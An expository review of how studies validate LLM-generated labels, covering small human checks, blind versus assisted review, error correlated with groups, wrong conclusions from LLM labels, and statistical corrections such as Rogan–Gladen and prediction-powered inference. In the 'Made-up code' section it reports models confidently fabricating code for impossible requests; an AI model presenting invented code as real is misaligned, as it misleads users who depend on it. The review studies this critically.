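Hospitals that run clinical trials need details such as doses and visit schedules from protocols that can exceed 100 pages. Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, tested their own company's extraction system on 23 protocols. To create the reference labels for scoring it, one person labelled all the protocols, GPT-4o and Claude 3 each produced another set of labels, and GPT-5 compared the three sets with the protocols and decided the final labels. Two experts then reviewed some of GPT-5's decisions.

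The experts confirmed all 24 decisions drawn at random, but the error rate could still be as high as about 14%. They also confirmed 35 of the 40 decisions in which GPT-5 had the least confidence. This suggests that low confidence is a useful warning, but the evidence is weak, because five errors scattered at random over the 64 decisions would all fall among those 40 about 9% of the time.

From these results, Babaeipour and colleagues estimate that their reference labels are about as accurate as "fully manual double-blind annotation". Nobody annotated the protocols that way for comparison, and the experts reviewed answers instead of writing their own.

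GPT-4o then scored the extraction system against these labels. The researchers refined GPT-4o's scoring prompt on 35 pairs that they had scored by hand. They report an average error below 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 5, apparently measured on the same 35 pairs. The system's published accuracy of 87.8% therefore depends on two small checks, one of which was not blind, while the other probably gave too favourable a result.

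### Made-up code

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, asked 17 models for code that cannot exist, such as code using a software package that nobody has published. They added some ordinary requests for comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each of the 6,137 responses refused, answered correctly or made something up. The 138 human labels give several different measures of this judge:

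| What the judge had to do | Count | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find made-up code (sensitivity) | 42 of 45 | 93% | 82% to 98% |
| Be right when it reports made-up code (precision) | 42 of 47 | 89% | 77% to 95% |
| Recognise refusals | 41 of 41 | 100% | 91% to 100% |
| Classify how the model behaved when it made code up | 28 of 42 | 67% | 52% to 79% |

The label in the last row records whether the model presented the code confidently, warned the user first, solved a different task or returned fragments. Dasu and colleagues sensibly call results based on this label "indicative rather than exact", but they omit this caveat from their abstract, where they report that two-thirds of the made-up responses were confident fabrications.

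In another check, the researchers labelled how 30 made-up responses would fail and agreed with the judge on 29. But the judge had put only 2% of all made-up responses in the category for code with invalid syntax. More than half of random samples of 30 would include none of these, so agreement on 29 out of 30 is almost no evidence of how well the judge recognises them.

### Posts about mental health

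In *LLM Use for Mental Health*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini to tag social media posts with the chatbot discussed, the user's sentiment, the mental health condition, the user's perspective and the values involved. A post about two chatbots could produce two instances, each with its own tags. Two researchers reviewed 162 instances, and a tag counted as correct only if both accepted it.

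That rule is strict, but the study reports only Krippendorff's alpha for each kind of tag, and a reader can't calculate the number of errors from it. Alpha was highest for the chatbot's name, at 1.00. If all 162 names were correct, the lower end of the interval would be 98%. If instances from the same post are always right or wrong together, the sample is effectively 100 posts and the lower end would be 96%.

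Reviewers also checked only the instances that the model had produced. If a post praised one chatbot and criticised another, and the model recorded only the praise, the omission would not have counted as an error. The check therefore measures something like precision, but not sensitivity.

Li and colleagues later had an LLM sort the perspectives into 12 themes. Two authors reviewed 100 rows and reached 100% agreement "after discussion". A confidence interval for 100 out of 100 would start at 96%, but it would be misleading here because the discussion may have removed the disagreements the check was supposed to count.

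### SparseAlign and 25 samples per model

COBOL is an old programming language that many large organisations still depend on, and few experts can read it. In *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*, Fandina, Amram and colleagues at IBM (2025) had six models explain the same 25 pieces of COBOL code. Seven experts scored the explanations from 1 to 7, but no two experts scored the same explanation, so nobody could measure how well they agreed. One model received only 21 scores.

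The researchers wanted to know which LLM judge ranks the models most like the experts do. Their method, SparseAlign, works as follows:

1. **Rank the models by their average human score.** Two models tie if their averages differ by no more than a sixth of the typical standard deviation, which was 0.23 points here.
2. **Break ties by a vote.** Each expert votes for the model to which he or she gave the higher average, with a weight proportional to the number of samples scored. Model 6 beat Model 1 by 0.56 to 0.44, and the margin of 0.12 is the confidence in that order. Pairs that were never tied have a confidence of 1.
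3. **Count the pairs that the judge orders differently.** Each counts according to its confidence, and the total is divided by the number of pairs.
4. **Combine this with the scores.** Average the result with the mean difference between the judge's and the experts' scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and subtract from 1.

A judge based on Llama 4 Maverick had a ranking error of 0.30 and a score error of 0.18, which average 0.24, so its alignment was 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. Llama 3 405B reached 0.74. For comparison, the researchers included a copy of the human scores with a tenth of them changed by one point, which got 0.87. They also included a judge that scored at random, which got 0.59, so an alignment of 0.76 is less impressive than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1.

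SparseAlign can use scores that ordinary agreement measures can't handle, and the artificial judges are a good idea. Its weakness is that it assigns a confidence of 1 to every pair that did not tie. Model 6 averaged 5.08 and Model 2 averaged 4.80, a gap just above the limit for a tie. The published scores give a 95% interval of −0.14 to 0.70 for that gap, so the experts may not prefer Model 6. By the stated rule, Model 3 should also have tied with the two leaders because it was only 0.22 points behind, but the published ranking puts it in a lower group.

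The ranking is also fragile. For the near-human judge, changing a tenth of the scores by one point reversed or tied three of the 13 pairs that SparseAlign treats as certain. The 0.02 difference between the two real judges is therefore too small to justify choosing one over the other, although IBM used the method to select judges that guided decisions about releasing models. Repeating the calculation on bootstrap samples of the 25 pieces of code would have shown how often the ranking changes.

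### Blind labelling and reviewing the model's answer

Reviewing the model's answer usually produces higher agreement than labelling blind. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 quotes from community conversations about COVID-19, either blind or with GPT-4's labels as suggestions. The researchers then scored the same GPT-4 labels against each set of majority labels:

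| | Blind | With text suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's average F1 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| F1 for "health education and support" | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Quotes that people labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

GPT-4's labels were identical in both columns, so the whole gain came from people adopting its suggestions. The last row matters for research as well as validation, because a motive that was rare in the blind labels became one of the most common. Reviewing the suggestions did not save time, although the workers also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. The labels were subjective and the annotators were crowd workers, so experts might be harder to sway.

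People also miss errors when there is a definite right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers but 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the written rules. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, and participants made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right value.

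The 24 confirmed protocol details are weaker evidence of accuracy if the reviewers missed errors. If 10% of such details were wrong, a review that caught every error would still find none in a sample of 24 about 8% of the time. Two reviewers who each independently caught 31% of errors would find none about 27% of the time. The experts in that study probably caught more errors than Beck's participants, but nobody measured how many more.

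Not every comparison with blind labelling shows a large effect. In the sentiment study *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, two annotators first corrected the model's labels for 40 fragments. Blind labelling lowered agreement only slightly and took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to correction for 160 more fragments. They give no figure for the blind agreement, and with two annotators and 40 fragments they could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the published scores, each annotator agrees slightly more with the model (0.82 and 0.80) than with the other annotator (0.79), as one would expect if both had started from the model's labels.

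*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether LLM agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, recover when a tool returns a wrong value. Participants first labelled each attempt as a success or failure without seeing the LLM judge's label. After the interface locked their answers, they saw the judge's labels and reasons for the same attempts and said whether they agreed.

Before the reveal, the majority of the three participants matched the judge on 76 of 100 attempts. After it, participants agreed with the judge in 252 of 300 individual answers (84%). The first figure counts majority answers and the second counts individual ones, but all three participants gave the same blind answer on 80 attempts, so between 208 and 248 of the 300 individual blind answers must have agreed with the judge. The reveal therefore raised agreement by 4 to 44 answers. Some participants may have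 noticed their own mistakes and others may have deferred to the judge, so Zhang and colleagues rightly treat the blind result as the main one.

Blind labelling has the opposite bias, because when people miss a case, the model's correct label counts as an error. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what texts reveal about their authors, annotators saw the model's labels only after their first judgement, and they had missed some cases that the model labelled correctly.

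Poor instructions can also lower blind agreement. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), eight annotators worked blind from brief instructions, while the LLM judge had a detailed rubric with examples. The results differed greatly from those of an earlier check with reconciled labels. The annotators also hardly agreed with one another: Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.135. Because their instructions differed, the annotators and the judge may have been doing different tasks.

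Re-examining the disagreements, as Dasu and colleagues did, corrects some human mistakes but leaves the ones that people and the model share. Suppose council staff and a model each label 90 of 100 letters correctly. If their mistakes fall on different letters, they agree on 80, and correcting the staff's ten mistakes raises agreement to 90, which is the model's true accuracy. If they share five mistakes, they agree on 90 letters at first and on 95 after the correction, five more than the model labelled correctly. Checking a random sample of the agreements as well can reveal shared mistakes. Publishing the blind agreement alongside the corrected figure would show readers how much the re-examination changed.

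### Running a blind check

Hegghammer (2026) complains in *Offline HTML for human validation* that published studies seldom explain how people recorded their labels. His solution is an offline web page written by a coding agent. In his project, an LLM scores statements by Western jihadis from 0 to 100 on each of 12 motivations, and he wants to compare these scores with a human reading.

The page shows one statement per screen, with the definition of each motivation beside its score box, and saves the answers automatically. The annotator then exports a spreadsheet and emails it back. The spreadsheet's column names match those of the model's scores, so a program can join the two.

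To keep the check blind, the annotator's file must not contain the model's scores, even in a hidden column. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) gave an outside annotator a form that omitted the automatic result and the name of the experimental condition, so that blinding was "a property of the file and not of an instruction". *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) took two other precautions. It drew its sample with a published random seed, which lets others reproduce the sample, and kept the original ratings unaltered beside the later corrections.

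### What a small check can find

A careful reader can often find an obvious failure in a few dozen items, without a precise error rate. Dasu and colleagues noticed that when a model reached its output limit without answering, the judge often recorded a refusal. They added a simple rule for these cases, which affected 33 responses.

Small checks can also show that a category is unclear. In the RITE study, 22 of the 24 disagreements were attempts that people accepted and the judge rejected. The judge required evidence for every important claim, but people sometimes accepted an answer that was broadly right. People counted 89 of the 100 attempts as successes and the judge counted 69, so a reader needs to know which definition a published success rate uses.

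Differences between groups are much harder to establish. *RideWay* (2026), another test of agents, compared blind human labels with the verdicts of a panel of LLM judges on 75 random attempts, divided into four tiers of models:

| Tier | Agreement | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 13 of 13 | 77% to 100% |
| B | 17 of 17 | 82% to 100% |
| C | 18 of 22 | 61% to 93% |
| D | 20 of 23 | 68% to 95% |

The panel may be less reliable for tiers C and D, which would distort comparisons between tiers, but the intervals overlap too much to tell how large the difference is. Dasu and colleagues had only about eight labelled responses per model, so their check can't show whether the judge treated all 17 models alike.

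A result may not hold for another collection either. All 23 protocols came from drug trials in Canada or the United States. Even if the experts had confirmed 2,400 details from those protocols, the error rate could differ for medical device trials, whose documents describe other procedures.

### Missing intervals

In an informal search of PsycINFO, a database of psychology research, Anglin found that fewer than half of the articles gave any measure of uncertainty. The share could be quite different in other fields. Anglin adds that the intervals researchers do report often come from methods unsuited to small samples or to several texts by the same author.

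Some studies give intervals for their findings but not for the check those findings depend on. Dasu and colleagues report that the best model made up code for 23% of impossible requests, with an interval from 18% to 28%. They calculated the interval by resampling the requests, so it accounts for the uncertainty from testing only 270 of them but assumes every label is correct. If the judge were more lenient with that model than with others, the true rate could lie outside the interval.

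The forecasting study reported a sensitivity of 4.3% for its blind check, with an interval of 2.6% to 6.7%. The annotators' agreement was low (kappa = 0.135), so another eight people with better instructions might have produced a very different estimate, despite the narrow interval.

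## Replications across many annotation tasks

Several teams have had language models redo the labelling for many published studies to test whether a model that did well on earlier tasks can be trusted on a new one. If it could, researchers could skip the slow work of checking labels by hand for every new task.

### Agreement from one task to the next

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) tested GPT-4, then the strongest model available, on 27 yes/no tasks from 11 social science datasets. The datasets were password-protected or came directly from their owners, so the answers were unlikely to be in GPT-4's training data. For each task, they based the prompt on the original study, improved it using 250 human-labelled texts, and measured GPT-4's performance on 1,000 others.

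Across 27 tasks, GPT-4 did well on average, with a median accuracy of 85% and a median F1 of 0.71. But F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.97, and either precision or sensitivity was below 50% in nine of the tasks. Even within one dataset of political speeches, F1 was 0.81 for one category and 0.26 for another.

Some of this variation comes from how common the categories were, because having few positives lowers precision and therefore F1. A low F1 doesn't always mean that the model was bad at identifying the category, though the false positives are still a problem for the researcher.

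A newer model shows a similar spread on ratings of empathy. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts and several LLMs rate 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. They used 21 rating questions from four different frameworks, with 50 conversations for each framework. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses on a scale. Between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the median expert rating, kappa ranged from 0.17 to 0.86. Both extremes come from the same 50 conversations:

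| How far did the supporter... | Kappa between pairs of experts | Kappa between Gemini and the median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage the other person to say more | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Give unsolicited advice | 0.54 to 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Validate the other person's emotions | 0.25 to 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Dismiss the other person's emotions | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.17 |

A kappa from fifty conversations is only a rough estimate, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.17 to 0.86. Someone who had checked Gemini only on encouragement would have badly overestimated its performance on dismissal. Expert–expert and expert–Gemini kappas had a correlation of 0.67 across the 21 questions, so agreement between experts was a useful guide to how well Gemini would do. It was not reliable, though, because the experts agreed moderately well on dismissal and Gemini still did poorly.

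Nakamura and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 14 political science tasks, with models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the seven tasks where the three human coders agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and average agreement between each model and the coders was between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the coders averaged 0.28 and the models 0.29 to 0.44. (These ranges leave out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse.)

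Part of the difficulty is that every task has a new codebook. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote an unclear one with explicit rules for mixed cases, alpha among human annotators rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small, older models got worse with the longer instructions. A good result on one task is therefore evidence about the model and the codebook together, and may not carry over to the next task.

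### Consistency and validity

Running a model several times measures consistency, meaning whether the model gives the same label again. This requires no human labels, but it can't replace a human check because it doesn't measure validity, which is whether the label captures what the researcher wants to measure. For example, a program that labels every text negative is perfectly consistent but not valid.

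Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, measured both on 1,350 financial news articles. Each of 14 models predicted five times, for every article, whether the news would help or hurt the company's share price the next day. Most models gave the same answer all five times for 88% to 98% of the articles. The least consistent, a small DeepSeek model, did so for 76%. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero, so high consistency was to be expected.

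They then compared the labels with sentiment labels from a commercial news service and with the shares' returns the next day, relative to the S&P 500 index. The models' mean accuracy was between 76% and 88% against the news service's labels, but at chance level against the returns. When the models predicted a rise, they were right 50% to 54% of the time.

The labels and their consistency were the same in both comparisons, so a researcher could not have used consistency to tell which use was justified. Neither reference is ideal, because the news service assigns its labels by looking for keywords in titles and subtitles, and share prices may already reflect public news by the next day. The poor result against the market therefore shows only that the models' labels were useless as forecasts, not that the models misread the articles.

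Nakamura and colleagues found that when a model's label for a text changes between runs, the text may be ambiguous, although this sign worked better for some models than for others.

### Errors that differ between groups

Researchers often label texts to compare groups, and then it matters which texts the model mislabels. Suppose a city council wants to know whether residents in the north report broken street lights more often than those in the south. It has 1,000 letters from each district, and the model labels 90% of each set correctly.

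| | Actual reports | Missed by the model | Wrongly flagged | Reports according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1: no real difference** | | | | |
| North | 300 | 20 | 80 | 360 |
| South | 300 | 80 | 20 | 240 |
| **Case 2: a real difference** | | | | |
| North | 360 | 80 | 20 | 300 |
| South | 240 | 20 | 80 | 300 |

In the first case, the model creates a false difference of 12 percentage points. This could happen if people in the south tend to write "it's pitch black again" without mentioning a light, while people in the north mention street lights when they complain about something else. The difference would be statistically significant, because 12 points is almost six standard errors. In the second case, the model hides a real difference of the same size.

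If the model had the same sensitivity and specificity in both districts, it could not create a difference between them on average. It would only shrink a real difference, multiplying it by sensitivity + specificity − 1, as happens when an imperfect judge compares two models.

The usual validation sample of 20 letters from each district would not reveal the problem, because the council would expect about two mistakes in each, too few to tell whether their direction differed. Labelling more letters with the model makes matters worse, because the false difference stays at 12 points while the confidence interval around it narrows.

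*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated this for a study of whether a new antibiotic causes a side effect such as a rash. Three artificial annotators labelled 10,000 patient records, and the drug's true effect, measured as a regression coefficient, was 1.0.

| Annotator's mistakes | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Completely random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Mostly missed side effects in patients on the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
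| Mostly missed side effects in patients on the older drug | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gave the best estimate. The other two were almost equally accurate, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous.

Yang and Wang also repeated two published studies with labels from eight LLMs. The first was a trial of a literacy programme in 30 American schools, where human graders' scores had shown an effect of 0.44 on pupils' writing. All eight models' scores also showed a positive effect, but a smaller one, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. Google's Gemma 3 27B came closest to the human estimate, although its scores were not the ones that correlated best with the human scores.

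The second study examined whether Russian state television mentions Russian officials more in good economic news than in bad. The original study, using crowd workers' labels, found that it does. Labels from Gemma 3 27B, which had come closest to the human result in the first study, and from one other model gave the opposite result. Close agreement with human results on one task is therefore not enough reason to trust a model on another. The crowd workers may have made mistakes, but the eight models cannot all be right, because their labels gave results in different directions.

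Newer models also differ in the kinds of mistakes they make. In a 2026 study listed by the Munich Center for Machine Learning, only GPT-5.2 had the same balance of false positives and false negatives as human annotators. The other models flagged too many texts about border control and economic competition. The more a newspaper or party discusses those subjects, the more these models' labels would overstate how often the category appears in its texts.

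### Wrong conclusions in 37 tasks

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets, which included tweets, news articles and party manifestos. Eighteen models labelled the texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels, using a logistic regression and the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups did not really differ.) A conclusion counted as wrong in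 any of three situations:

- **False positive:** the model's labels show a significant difference and the human labels do not.
- **Missed effect:** the human labels show a significant difference and the model's labels do not.
- **Reversed effect:** both show a significant difference, but in opposite directions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, where people found no difference | 26% | 26% | 26% | 8% |
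| Missed effects, where people found one | 32% | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Reversed effects, where people found one | 4% | 5% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 32% | 50% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three rows, which assumes that half of all tested hypotheses are true. If so, about 28% of the significant differences found with GPT-4o's labels would be false positives, and another 5% or so would be in the wrong direction. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the size of the difference was off by 41% on average.

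The 31% could be too high or too low. The human result is itself an estimate, and a trivial change in p from 0.049 to 0.051 counts as a wrong conclusion. About half of the hypotheses compared texts with and without a keyword, such as "economy", and the keyword itself may affect a model's labels. On the other hand, the researchers removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than real ones.

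The models are also old. The strongest ones tested, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, date from 2024 and early 2025. Current models may well do better, though it is unclear by how much. Moving from the 8-billion-parameter Llama to the 70-billion one lowered the risk by only 5 points. Nakamura and colleagues tested much newer models, but their main results concern agreement, not the conclusions of the original studies. Yang and Wang tested conclusions, but only for two studies and with models that anyone can download.

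Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that tested LLM annotation for social science or gave advice about it. Of these, 85 recommended it at least under some conditions, and 48 of the 85 ignored validation. Only four of the 93 mentioned that LLM labels could lead to false conclusions in a later analysis.

### What makes a wrong conclusion more likely

The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology and the framing of issues. Better labels lowered the risk on average, but in one task with 489 essays, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

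Results close to the significance threshold were the least reliable. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the model's labels produced a false positive in nearly 70% of cases. The model doesn't account for all of this, because a few changed labels can move such a result across the threshold, and a second team of people would also label a few items differently. But errors were still common when the p-value was far from 0.05.

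Baumann and colleagues estimated how much each factor contributed to wrong conclusions. Of the variation that their statistical model explained, whether there had been a significant difference to begin with accounted for 57%, the task for 21%, distance from the threshold for 10%, F1 for 8%, and the type of prompt for about 0.1%. Together, these factors explained only 15% of the total variation, so most wrong conclusions remained unpredictable.

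The small share for prompts covers only whether a prompt included worked examples and how detailed it was. If better wording raised F1, the benefit counted under F1. A factor with little effect on average can still decide a particular result. Across all the models and prompts, at least one combination produced a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where people had found none. With only the seven best models, the figure was 70%. For 98% of the real differences, at least one combination hid the difference, and for 68%, at least one reversed it.

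A dishonest researcher could therefore try combinations of models and prompts until one gave the desired result, and readers would find this hard to detect. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts publicly in advance and reporting every combination tried. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to a model that has not been released yet, so that nobody can try it out beforehand.

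Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between human agreement and the risk of a wrong conclusion, but one would have been hard to detect in their data. They had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so most tasks with a known alpha had a value of exactly 1, and only five had a lower one. Their advice not to use high agreement to justify skipping validation is sound, but the evidence doesn't show that human agreement is irrelevant. They also report that passing the alternative annotator test, a test of whether a model can replace a person, did not guarantee correct conclusions.

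### Are 100 human labels better than 100,000 from a model?

The study claims that "100 human annotations outperform 100K LLM annotations" at avoiding false positives. The 100K is not literal, since no task used more than 10,000 texts. With 100 human labels and no model, about 10% of the hypotheses with no real difference came out as significant. When the researchers added model labels for the remaining texts without correction, the share rose to between 30% and 40%.

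One reason is that the human labels were correct by definition, because they came from the same set that determined the right answer. The other is that the sample was small. Suppose the council's model creates a false difference of only 3 points, flagging 31.5% of letters in the north and 28.5% in the south. A test on 5,000 letters from each district would find this difference significant about 90% of the time, but a test on 50 from each would do so only about 6% of the time. So 100 labels from the model would also have produced few false positives, because a sample that small rarely shows any significant difference.

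Real differences go unnoticed for the same reason. If 40% of letters in the north and 30% in the south report broken lights, a researcher who samples 50 letters from each district would miss the difference about 82% of the time, even with perfect human labels. With 500 from each, the researcher would miss it about 9% of the time.

Random labels had an even lower false positive rate (8%) than the 100 human labels, but they missed nearly every real effect, so a low false positive rate is not enough to recommend a method. The claim is most useful to someone who is about to announce a new finding and for whom a false positive would be worse than a missed effect.

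On the overall measure, using 1,000 human labels alone did better on average than any method that used a model. It led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time. But this comparison favours the human labels, because the full dataset's human labels define the right answer and the sample could include as much as 70% of them. A council with 1,000 labels for 50,000 letters would have no such advantage. When very few human labels were available, adding labels from a strong model lowered the overall risk.

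Choosing the model that did best on the human-labelled texts also helped, by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. The researchers also tested statistical corrections that combine human and model labels. These reduced false positives but raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 points compared with using uncorrected labels.

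## Using human labels to correct LLM-based estimates

When a model passes a validation check, researchers usually calculate their results from its labels and discard the human ones. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes keeping the human labels in the final estimate to correct for the model's mistakes, so the model doesn't have to pass a check first. A poor model makes the estimate less precise, but under the right conditions the estimate stays unbiased.

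### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Suppose the council wants to know what share of its letters complain about blocked drains, and the model flags 12% of them. Some of those letters are real complaints and the rest are false alarms:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives:

observed share = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share

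Subtracting the false positive rate and dividing leaves the true share on its own:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. If the LLM flags 12% of letters as drain complaints, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, the corrected share is (0.12 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.75, or 2.7%, so most of the flagged letters would be false alarms.

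If the specificity comes from 27 correct labels on 30 negative letters, its Wilson interval runs from 74% to 97%, and the corrected share varies enormously within that range:

| Specificity | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 74% (lower limit) | −24%, so zero |
| 87% (26 of 30) | −2%, so zero |
| 90% (27 of 30) | 2.7% |
| 93% (28 of 30) | 6.8% |
| 97% (upper limit) | 11% |

Drain complaints could make up anywhere from 0% to about 11% of the letters. One more false alarm among the 30 would have pushed the estimate below zero, and one fewer would have more than doubled it. Sensitivity has little effect here, since raising it from 75% to 95% only lowers the corrected share from 3.1% to 2.4%.

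Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* gives an approximate variance that explains both results:

variance ≈ [Var(observed share) + (true share)² × Var(sensitivity) + (1 − true share)² × Var(specificity)] / J²

J is sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. When the category is rare, the formula gives almost full weight to the uncertainty in specificity and almost none to the uncertainty in sensitivity. For the drain letters, it produces an interval from about −11% to 17%. The formula relies on the same normal approximation as the Wald interval and has the same fault in small samples.

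Dividing by J² makes corrected estimates from weak models very imprecise. The job site Indeed simulated models with a J of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 and a true share of 30%. With 100 human labels, half of them positive, the formula gives standard errors of about 4, 9 and 54 percentage points, the last of which would make the corrected estimate worthless.

The job site Indeed also used the correction to decide what to work on next. It wanted to estimate the share of poor job recommendations it could fix with information its system could already represent. An LLM classified about 4,000 records, and people reviewed about 100 of them. The estimated share was 56.4% from the LLM's labels alone and 66.6% after correction, with an interval from 47.9% to 85.3%.

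If those 100 records were a simple random sample, the company could have estimated the share from the human labels alone. An estimate of about two-thirds from 100 records has an interval of roughly 9 points either way, half the width of Indeed's. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the human labels only to measure the model's error rates, so it ignores the direct evidence they provide about the share. The correction makes more sense when the human-labelled texts can't provide that evidence, for example because the researcher deliberately balanced the categories.

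### Adding the average difference between people and the model

With a random sample, a simpler correction is available. The researcher calculates the share from the model's labels for the whole collection, then adds the average difference between human and model labels in the sample:

corrected share = model's share in the collection + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference (PPI). The idea comes from work on measurement error in the early 1990s, according to conference slides from NBER, the American economics research organisation.

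In the earlier sample of 40 street-light letters, people labelled 10 positive and the model labelled 11. If a positive label counts as 1 and a negative one as 0, the human label minus the model label is +1 for the two positive letters the model missed, −1 for the three it wrongly labelled positive and 0 for the other 35. The average difference is −1/40, or −2.5 percentage points. If the model labels 30% of all 10,000 letters positive, adding this average gives a corrected share of 27.5%.

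The model flagged 27.5% of the sample but 30% of the collection, so the sample probably contained slightly too few reports. The correction adds this 2.5-point difference to the human estimate, raising it from 25% to 27.5%.

A refinement, PPI++, multiplies the model's contribution by a number λ, usually between 0 and 1, chosen to make the interval as narrow as possible. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. For the street-light letters, the best value is about 0.66.

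| Method | Estimate | 95% interval, normal approximation | Human labels needed for the same precision without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 human labels alone | 25.0% | ±13.4 points | 40 |
| PPI | 27.5% | ±11.0 points | about 60 |
| PPI++ | 26.6% | ±9.9 points | about 74 |

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) show in *Large Language Models* that this kind of correction is more precise than the human labels alone only if the model is accurate enough. With a very large collection and no λ, the differences between human and model labels have to vary less than the human labels. For the street-light letters, the variance is 0.124 for the differences and 0.188 for the human labels.

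A rare category can fail this condition even when the model seems accurate. If 5% of letters are positive and the model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the differences between human and model labels have a variance of 0.092, compared with 0.048 for the human labels themselves. Plain PPI would then give a wider interval than using the human labels alone. Choosing λ well prevents this in large samples, but 40 letters give only a rough estimate of the best value.

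### Why random selection matters more than accuracy

Suppose the council used a program that flags every letter. Its share would be 100%, and the average difference in the sample would be −75 points, because people labelled 30 of the 40 letters negative. The corrected share would be 25%, the same as the estimate from the human labels alone. A useless model therefore neither improves the estimate nor biases it.

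Choosing the wrong letters to label biases the corrected estimate. If staff reviewed only the 11 letters that the model had flagged, they would find three false alarms and no missed reports. The average difference would be −27 points, and the corrected share would fall to about 3%. Labelling thousands more flagged letters would not remove this bias, because the missed reports would never enter the sample.

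In a random sample, the average difference between the human and LLM labels is an unbiased estimate of the average difference in the whole collection, whatever kinds of mistakes the model makes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that the validity of both PPI and a related method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), therefore depends on how the researcher selected the labelled texts and requires no assumption about how the model errs.

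DSL also works when some texts have a higher chance of selection than others, provided that the researcher knows each chance and none is zero. It gives every text a corrected label:

corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

Texts without a human label keep the model's prediction as their corrected label. If staff label 40 of 10,000 letters at random, each letter has a 0.4% chance of selection, so the difference between its human label and the prediction is multiplied by 250. If the model misses a report and predicts 0, the letter's corrected label is 250. That value is not meaningful for a single letter, but the corrected labels give the right average over the collection. The researcher can use them as the outcome in a regression.

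DSL can use the LLM's label as the prediction, but it usually trains another model to predict the human label from the LLM's label and other facts about the text. The model that predicts a text's label is trained only on other texts.

Kim's doubly robust estimator, which comes from research on missing data, has the same structure. "Doubly robust" means that it works if either the predictions or the selection chances are right. Researchers set the selection chances themselves and so know they are right, which means the estimator works even if the LLM's predictions are poor.

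Fang and colleagues list free software for these corrections, including ppi_py for Python and dsl and ipd for R. The ipd package handles means, quantiles, and linear and logistic regressions in which the LLM's label is the outcome.

### How many human labels the model can replace

Kim starts from the number of human labels that a study would need without a model, n\*. If the LLM labels N texts and people label a random n of them, the study has the same precision when:

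1 / n\* = (1 / N) × [1 + (N/n − 1) × (1 − R²)]

R² is the squared correlation between the human labels and the predictions made from the model's labels. It measures how much of the variation in the human labels the model can predict. Solving for n gives:

n = N × (1 − R²) / (N/n\* − R²)

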